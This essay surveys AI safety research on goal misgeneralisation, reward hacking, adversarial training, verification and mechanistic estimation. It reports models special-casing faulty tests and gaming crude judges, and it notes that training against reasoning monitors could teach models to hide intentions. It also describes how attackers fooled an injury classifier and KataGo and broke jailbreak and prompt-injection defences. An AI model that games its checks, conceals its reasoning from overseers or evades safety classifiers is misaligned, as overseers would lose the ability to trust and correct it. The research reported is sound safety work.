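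A learner may also be able to adapt to new situations by experiencing them, even without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on the test levels without any reward information. This approach still requires access to those levels before the agent's mistakes matter.

Other cases are harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In all these experiments, the researchers also knew which feature to vary, but Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed during any training run. Their example is an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants when it should have learned to arrange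 whatever kind of meeting its user prefers. Few people designing such an assistant in 2018 would have thought to include pandemic conditions in its training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting a second algorithm look for the situations that matter. They call each possible situation a level, $\theta$. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on that level, the policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible policy:

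$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average of $V$ over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta)$$

In practice, an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the mouse heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, the adversary can raise its regret by putting the cheese elsewhere, and can keep doing so until the mouse looks for the cheese. The adversary doesn't need to be told that the corner is the misleading feature. Choosing levels with low reward would work less well, because the adversary could fill training with levels that no policy can solve, on which regret is zero.

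The paper proves two theorems about this. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce the true reward by more than some amount $C$. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a share $\beta$ of use, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ordinary training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy good enough to pass training pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short of the best true reward by more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, that policy falls short of the best reward by at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in use. As with policy B for the pump, the theorem shows only that training might produce such a policy, because it makes no assumption about inductive biases.

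The second theorem says that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true reward in use, whatever mixture of levels it meets. This is a real worst-case guarantee, but it has conditions:

- The adversary must be able to produce every kind of level that can occur in use. A sensor that does not exist yet is still out of reach.
- The reward must be correct on the strange levels the adversary finds, which may be the levels where a reward function is least reliable.
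- Training must actually get close to the optimum. The theorem allows for an imperfect adversary, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to its imperfection.
- The policy must be able to observe which level it is on. If it cannot, the bound has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid.

Making catastrophes rare requires a very small $\varepsilon$. If a good treatment scores 1 and a lethal dose scores 0, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows a lethal dose in one treatment out of a hundred. The pump's makers would need an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a billion to expect at most one death in a billion uses.

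Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games: cheese in the corner of a maze, cheese on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents given ordinary training on randomly generated levels kept misgeneralising until that share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. These thresholds, together with the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun, suggest there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

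The regret-based methods mostly needed a smaller share of distinguishing training levels. In the corner game, all of them worked at 1% and some at lower shares. The best combination stored high-regret levels, edited them to make similar ones, and calculated exactly how well a perfect player would do. It was robust in every game at every share above zero, including one in 100,000. When no training levels were distinguishing, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

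The best possible score can be calculated exactly in a small maze, but not in most real tasks. The more practical methods estimate it from the agent's highest score so far on a level. In keys and chests, the agent rarely got high scores on distinguishing levels by luck, so the estimates were too low and the adversary measured little regret where there was a lot. The method with level editing then did worse than ordinary training. The researchers hope that more capable systems will also make more capable adversaries. That seems plausible, but the adversary would need a standard of excellent performance for tasks that the agent cannot yet do.

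### Goals left over from earlier training

A chatbot is trained in several stages with different objectives, so the reward in the last stage may explain only part of its behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in a much simpler setting. They trained 12 small networks as agents that walk through mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They then retrained copies of each agent on eight further goals, one per copy, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training.

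Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned to pursue by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, some of which included colours or shapes that had never been goals. A simple ranking described the choices well, even though training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects. The ranking gave each object a score, like a chess rating, and the difference between two scores gave the probability of choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

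The agents' choices depended on their training history. Shape usually affected those choices more than colour. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals did share a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

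Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. It summarises an agent by ten weights, $w$, one for each colour or shape, and an object's value is roughly the sum of the weights of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target, $1/\tau$. If $\phi$ lists the features of the goal, training changes the weights from $w_0$ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

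The matrix $S$ lets some features have more influence than others and lets the agent confuse similar features. A simpler case without these complications shows how an agent can still favor an old goal after training on a new one. Suppose the target is 2 and all the weights start at zero. The agent first trains on red diamonds, so red and diamond each get a weight of 1. It then trains on red crosses. Red already supplies 1 of the 2 points needed, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross, and leaves diamond at 1. A red diamond is now worth 2.5 and a red cross 2. When the agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts it will reach the diamond about 62% of the time, even though the latest reward was entirely for crosses and the agent did well on it.

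The researchers' model fitted all 298 agents with 57 shared constants, including the agents they had added that trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so the order explains only a small part of the variation.

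These results come from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single random seed per agent, and chatbots are much larger. The correct choice is also often unclear, because the designers never said whether a red diamond is better than a black cross. The study therefore measures how goals carry over to new situations, not how often they carry over badly. It does give some reason for optimism, because designers might be able to plan around a pattern that a simple model can predict.

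### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

In the games, problems appeared when the test situations differed from those in training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) reports a case where a language model became more likely to cheat even though the tasks stayed the same and every training answer was acceptable.

They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that came with test cases. One test case in each problem was wrong. A program could pass it only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong answer for that particular input. The researchers counted this as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

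1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled up to ten solutions per problem, selected ones without hacks and filtered out any hacks that remained. A language model did the judging. The researchers also checked many samples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
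3. They trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed, so that it saw an ordinary request followed by an honest solution.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, the hack rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The post reports that training on honest solutions with the instruction to hack removed produced nearly as much hacking as normal training on only hacks. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading because the normal training kept the instruction, so the model may have learned to hack when told to rather than unprompted. The objection seems right, but hacking still increased relative to the original model, which is the fairer comparison.

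The effect also depends on how much a model hacked before training. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions with the instruction removed, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. All three models hacked more than they did after training with the instruction kept.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% included a plan to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning mentioned the faulty test and discussed adding a workaround, but the model then wrote a correct function. Training on this text makes the correct function more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to consider workarounds without being prompted.

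Some of the effect may come from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output does not visibly express it. This works mainly between models with the same origin, so the results on other models suggest that it is not the whole explanation. Azarbal later commented that both mechanisms were probably at work. Several readers suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning to help separate the two, and the researchers agreed that this test would be valuable.

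The filter worked like a reward of 1 for honest solutions and 0 for hacks, and its judgements of the finished programs were about as accurate as anyone could ask. But training also reinforced the model's reasoning, which the filter did not score. A fully correct reward would have to score the reasoning too, and designers who read a plan to special-case a test would probably not want to encourage it. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can be perfect for results and still reinforce bad reasoning, though it does not quite show that a fully correct reward can teach hacking. The finding matters because a programming test, like a win at Go, checks only the result.

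As a remedy, the researchers considered scoring the model's reasoning as well, but they noted that training against a monitor of that reasoning has a reputation as a forbidden technique. A model trained this way might learn to leave its intentions out of the text without giving them up.

Readers also disagreed about what the experiment shows about reward in general. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, took it as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. One reply accepted that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, but argued that it may not strengthen the hidden computation that originally produced the words, because training pushes the network towards the easiest way to produce them. The experiment tests only the claim about written reasoning. Another reader, commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*,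 questioned whether training and testing matched, since the researchers had filtered hacks out of only one of them.

The paper says that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. It confirms the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, a follow-up, used a deliberately flawed reward, with a judge scoring answers by crude measures such as keywords or length. GPT-4.1-mini produced 50 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it on the ones that scored best. Normally this taught the model to game the measures, but adding certain phrases to the training prompts prevented it. In the earlier experiment, the same kind of change had made a model worse even though the labels were good. What a model learns from an answer therefore depends partly on the request that the answer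 appears to address.

### When the reward is flawed

A flawed reward can cause bad behaviour well beyond the tasks a model is trained on. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this in a study of reward hacking in production training, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the model could earn reward by exploiting flaws in its tasks. Brown and Young cite the study among several findings of unexpected and often worrying behaviour in leading AI systems, particularly after further training on new objectives.

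One possible explanation is that some habits of thought help with many kinds of cheating. For example, a model that learns to work out how a grader will check its answer can use the same skill on other tasks. The perfect-labels experiment suggests that training can strengthen such habits even when it never rewards a successful hack. Fixing the flaws in the tasks would remove the reward for cheating in Anthropic's case, but the perfect-labels experiment needs a different remedy because the labels on its programs were already correct.

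### How common is the failure in practice?

Experiments have established that goal misgeneralisation exists. In several games, different research teams have trained competent agents on a correct reward and found that they pursued the wrong goal. These experiments do not show how often this happens in the systems that people use. Shah and colleagues say that many of their own examples were designed to fail, so they are little evidence of how likely failure is. In most of the newer studies, the researchers also chose the misleading feature in advance.

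It is hard to measure how often goal misgeneralisation happens in real chatbots, because someone first has to establish what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This may be goal misgeneralisation, since the model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with a harmful one. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the model was doing what the reward encouraged. Shah and colleagues could not decide which explanation was right, even with help from one of InstructGPT's creators, who guessed that the ratings for these answers were inconsistent.

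They suggested a more systematic approach, which is to vary in tests the features that stay fixed throughout training, and count how many cause the system to pursue a wrong goal. Brown and Young's 276 pairs of objects come fairly close to this for agents in a maze. For a chatbot, someone would have to decide which features to vary and what the right behaviour would be in each case, and the count would leave out any feature that nobody thought of.

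## Can testing, adversarial training or verification rule out catastrophe?

A test shows how a system behaves only in the cases someone chose to test. In 2018 Christiano described three techniques that might help with the cases tests miss. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains the model on them. Verification looks for a mathematical proof that a model never gives a forbidden output. Transparency means looking inside a model to see how it produces its behaviour. Christiano wrote that if nobody could make machine learning work in the worst case, this would cast doubt on whether aligned machine learning was feasible. All three techniques looked very difficult to him, but he was hopeful and had found no convincing reason why they had to fail.

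### Benign and malign failures

Christiano was hopeful partly because he aimed to rule out only malign failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues an unintended goal. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness. KataGo's loss of a ring of stones is benign in this sense, while the coin agent that skilfully runs past the coin is a small, harmless example of a malign failure. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures worried him more because they could be disastrous without any other dangerous technology, but he also thought them less likely and possibly avoidable.

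One kind can lead to the other. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may well find a strategy that exploits the error, so a small lack of competence leads to powerful optimisation against the person. Christiano hoped to prevent this by aiming for corrigible systems, which help people stay in control and correct mistakes, but he called this highly speculative.

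The narrower aim also leaves out some serious failures. If an infusion pump misreads an unusual patient and gives a lethal dose, the failure counts as benign even though it kills the patient. Christiano accepted that benign failures could pose an existential risk in high-stakes situations, much as human incompetence can.

### Searching for failures

An adversary that finds no failures may have missed some. Christiano gives the example of a model whose $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 25th would take just over a year and the 35th more than a thousand years, so a thousandfold increase in effort turns up only ten more failures. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure and will produce some of the failures that the search missed.

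He therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier. Researchers could give it tools for seeing inside the model. They could also let it change some of the model's internal computation directly, instead of having to construct a realistic input with the same effect. They would need to limit these changes, because an adversary with full control over the computation could make any model fail.

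Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubted that this would be enough. He replied that an adversary with enough extra information might find every way a model can fail, but it would be very hard to know that it had. Christiano had conceded this for a plain search over inputs, and he proposed stronger adversaries to try to get around it. His proposals don't include a way to tell when the search is complete.

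Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much a practical search for failures could improve reliability in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each continuation was to introduce an injury and blocked it if the estimate was too high. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe. The researchers chose this task because people can easily recognise injuries but can't write a rule that covers every way of describing one.

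The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote sentences that described injuries but that the classifier accepted. In the second, another language model paraphrased those sentences. In the third, contractors rewrote texts using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data they had collected so far.

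Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones, even though the classifier rejected more than half of what the language model generated.

Deliberate attacks were cheaper than random testing. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier in randomly sampled text would require labelling 30,000 examples, costing about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. But doubling the time an attack takes is a modest gain for a system meant to avoid even one catastrophe. One reader of the results had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude.

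Adversarial training didn't noticeably help on ordinary text either. In a test of about 100,000 excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries. Two failures are too few to detect even a halving of the failure rate.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concedes that the project fell well short of its goal and that the first announcement was too positive. After publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to construct a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the cut-off of roughly 0.2%.

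Redwood Research suggests several reasons in the post. The researchers asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as vague hints that someone had been hurt the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on blatant failures like the exploding eyes. The researchers also updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks, which let contractors reuse simple tricks. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of its attackers' sentences, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

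Most of these failures were benign, since the small classifier often didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A larger model would probably make fewer of them without being any better aligned. The researchers proposed studying catastrophes that require competence, such as hacking a data centre, because a well-intentioned model can avoid those by not doing them. They also warned against reading their result as proof that adversarial training cannot work, because they had made too many avoidable mistakes.

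### Go programs under attack

Go gives adversarial training better conditions. The rules determine who won, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the defending program, KataGo, is far stronger than any human. KataGo's defence also has two hand-written parts, which let us compare a designed limit (the passing rule) with a designed procedure that relies on a learned network (the search).

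The passing rule eliminated the failure it was written for. Wang and colleagues found that their original adversary lost all 1,000 games once KataGo could no longer pass early. That adversary had taken only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary that exploits ring-shaped groups took about 14%, so the rule did make a successful attack require much more computation.

Searching more positions helped KataGo against the ring attack but didn't stop it. The adversary won 95.7% of games when the restricted KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 82% of 50 games when the unrestricted version searched a million. It still won most games at ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so searching even more is hardly practical. The network's estimates, which guide the search, are badly wrong about ring-shaped groups.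 KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

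Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already been starting a small share of its practice games from hand-made ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

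| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

For comparison, the researchers estimated that the convolutional KataGo becomes superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent. It did much worse against deep search, winning only 4% of games when the opponent searched 4,096 positions per move, so the nine rounds of adversarial training did make the program harder to beat.

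Four of the five adversaries in the table used some version of the ring attack. Changes in the size of the ring or the stones inside it hardly matter to a human defender, but they were enough to defeat a program that had trained on earlier versions. The other adversary won 91% of its games with a new attack. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to prevent the recapture. The attack worked even though KataGo was given the moves that rule forbade.

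The nine rounds also show how misleading an unsuccessful search for attacks can be. In three of them the adversary did poorly, so anyone who had stopped testing there would have thought KataGo was robust. But the adversary from the last round beat every version, including those from these three rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The researchers suggest that faster attack methods could find enough attacks to cover every weakness, but that depends on how many distinct weaknesses there are, which nobody knows.

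Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in October 2025. They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for most of them.

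None of this refutes Christiano's narrower hope about malign failures, because the failures in the Go games are benign and those in Redwood's stories mostly are too. But the experiments count against treating a search that finds no failures as proof of safety. Adversarial training can find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss, and repairing them is worthwhile. The researchers who trained KataGo and the injury classifier still could not know how many failures were left.

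### Proving that no failure exists

Verification would supply that knowledge for a precisely stated property. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of permitted outputs $Y$, a verifier tries to prove

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The set $X$ can contain infinitely many inputs. If the proof succeeds, no adversary can find a failure in $X$.

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. Suppose a pump receives two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and calculates the dose as

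$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

Each $\max$ is a ReLU, the kind of unit most networks use. It passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We want to prove that the dose never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each can be at most 1, so this method proves only that the dose is at most 2.

The quick method fails because it allows both units to be large at once, which cannot happen. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the right-hand unit is zero and the dose is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2 \ge x_1$, the left-hand unit is zero and the dose is again at most 1. The property therefore holds for every possible pair of readings.

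The computation needed for case splitting grows quickly with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that splits a unit into cases only when it cannot solve the problem without doing so. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

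Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles describing its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system followed the one with the lowest score. One property required that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They proved this for the networks on which they tested it. For some other properties, the solver found a counterexample or ran out of time.

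A proof like this covers only what the network advises. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and whether the sensors are right, so guaranteeing separation requires a proof about effects on the world.

Researchers have since tried verifiers on larger networks. In 2022 the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task was to prove that the classifier's answer would stay the same when particular pictures were changed slightly, with changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. Such a proof covers only one picture and its near copies, so it doesn't show that the classifier will label the next photograph correctly. A language model with a trillion parameters would also be more than 7,000 times as large as VGG-16.

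Size may not be the main obstacle. Christiano thought specification looked more like a fatal problem, because nobody knows how to write down the set $Y$ for a general assistant. ACAS Xu can give only five pieces of advice, so it is easy to say which answer is wrong. There is no comparable list of the harmful things a chatbot might write, and whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who reads it and why.

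As a partial solution, Christiano proposed using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification. Designers would then verify that a fast model never gives an answer the slow one would reject. The slow model isn't needed during use, so it can be as slow as they will tolerate. Somebody still has to establish that the slow model is trustworthy, and he hoped to do this in stages through amplification, starting with a model simple enough to check.

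Shah considered this possible in theory but very resource-intensive. He wrote that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, and that a worst-case guarantee might require orders of magnitude more queries than training did. Christiano answered that the resources needed depend on the property. If a model needs nearly all its capacity to do its job but could easily satisfy the safety property, verification might add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that his objection was not a clear obstacle. Verification remains a reasonable possibility, but neither could point to a model for which anyone had done it.

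### Looking inside the model

Transparency might help reveal failures that behaviour alone does not. Christiano imagines aliens who breed simulated humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans answer faithfully in every test, but if the aliens could read their minds, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

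He argues that malign failures should leave traces during ordinary operation. Training makes a model intelligent only by improving what it does in training, so a part that never does anything there cannot become intelligent. A competent malign failure must therefore use machinery that also runs in training, and the model must in some sense be checking for the conditions under which it would behave differently. Researchers could look for that check in ordinary episodes, even if the conditions never occur. The argument helps much less with benign failures, because a pump that extrapolates badly need not be checking for anything.

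Shah objected that transparency improves safety but does not guarantee it, because nobody can promise that the tools will reveal every failure in a form people understand. He also thought the argument assumed that models do not generalise well beyond their training. Christiano replied that the argument requires only that the intelligent parts of a model do something during training. Shah accepted this clarification, but his objection about guarantees still holds.

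Another risk of using transparency tools during training is that designers who repeatedly remove the failures they can see may be left with failures the tools don't reveal. Christiano advised a team with unreliable tools to treat the discovery of even one catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to use a network's weights, its learned parameters, to calculate how it will behave. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's shift that year to the concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Such a method might estimate how often a failure would occur even if no test ever produced one.

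ARC calls such methods mechanistic. It has no precise definition of the term, but usually explains that a mechanistic method never assumes unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A researcher at ARC illustrates this with the numbers below $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Each number gets a score of $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

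Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with a score of $+1$ and 480 with $-1$, for a total of 40. If we relied on sampling, we would estimate the average as $40/1000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two scores should be about equally common, and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the argument is wrong, this estimate may be far off. ARC is betting that whenever such an argument fails, it fails for a reason that someone can find and build into a better estimate.

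ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success with neural networks. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple network that alternates between taking weighted sums and applying a function such as ReLU. The task was to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

One unit can show how this is possible without running the network. If the input to a ReLU has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is exactly

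$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

ARC's algorithm does this kind of calculation layer by layer through the network. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution, including its mean, its variance and how far it departs from a bell curve.

Sampling takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to get an error of about $\varepsilon$. For a network with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, those runs take time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided the desired error is small enough relative to the width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised the code for the hardware.

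The results for rare events are more relevant to catastrophe. With about as much computation as $N$ samples would need, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. If it did as well on the pump's controller, the computation needed for a million simulated treatments could be enough to estimate a failure rate of one in 100 million. A talk on ARC's earlier work, *Low probability estimation*, also reports that methods with access to a model's internals beat naive sampling.

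The pump's controller is a trained network, though, and ARC's algorithm depends on the weights being random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that the estimates are good on average over random weights as the layers become infinitely wide, which doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network. Training creates the kind of unusual structure that could make the estimate wrong, and a model that behaves well in order to deceive its designers would be an extreme case of this.

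ARC hopes to handle this by monitoring training. As training adds structure to the weights, a second procedure would record that structure and pass it to the estimator as advice. Monitoring may be necessary because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Inspecting the weights of a finished network scrambled this way would be hopeless, but someone who had followed every step of training might still know what the network contained.

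With a good estimator, designers could train the model directly to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe ever appeared in the samples. ARC tried a small version of this idea by training one network to imitate another using only estimates. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training.

Most of the plan remains unsolved. The researcher at ARC says that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that it would be a major warning sign if this continued. The group has also spent little time on real data, whose distribution nobody can write down as a formula. The estimator requires a mathematical definition of catastrophe, so the specification problem applies here too. Even if everything worked, designers would have an estimate that the risk is acceptably small, which is weaker than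 a proof that catastrophe cannot happen.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He thinks neural networks very likely have explanations of the kind ARC seeks, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

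## Could a capable AI be built without opaque learning?

With adversarial training, verification and transparency, researchers start with a trained network and then try to find out what it might do. Another option is to build an AI out of parts that people can already analyse.

The case for building AI without opaque learning starts with how neural networks are made. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) told US senators that machine learning is closer to growing an AI than to building one. It quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that people designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. Developers therefore have little besides a network's past behaviour to help them predict what it will do in a new situation. Someone who understands every part of a system can reason about the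 situation in advance.

Understood parts are also easier to combine. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that if a system consists of separate modules, designers can combine guarantees about the modules into a guarantee about the whole. Suppose an infusion pump's sensor is always within 2% of the true value, its program sets a dose in exact proportion to the reading, and its valve delivers within 3% of that dose. The dose delivered can then be at most about 5% too high ($1.02 \times 1.03 \approx 1.051$), whatever the patient's condition. Nobody can do this calculation for a network that turns raw signals into a valve setting in one step. But the 2% figure is a claim about the physical world, and *Research Priorities* acknowledges that designers of robots and similar systems know that world only partly.

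### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI made the most ambitious attempt to act on this argument. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced research, begun the year before, into "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start. He wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the training method behind nearly all deep learning, that would be as broadly applicable but much easier to align. He didn't expect it to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, or to classify images any time soon.

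He argued that training a system to optimise for a target does not necessarily produce one that pursues it. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented birth control. He thought making current systems more robust would not solve this, because an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

MIRI's researchers did not want to return to the purely symbolic AI of earlier decades either. They wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a language that makes programmers state precisely what kind of input and output each function has. Their main aim was what Soares called deconfusion, being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about what "optimisation" meant.

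MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could judge the work only by MIRI's own reports. By the end of 2019 it was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that they thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before someone built an AI as capable as people across the board.

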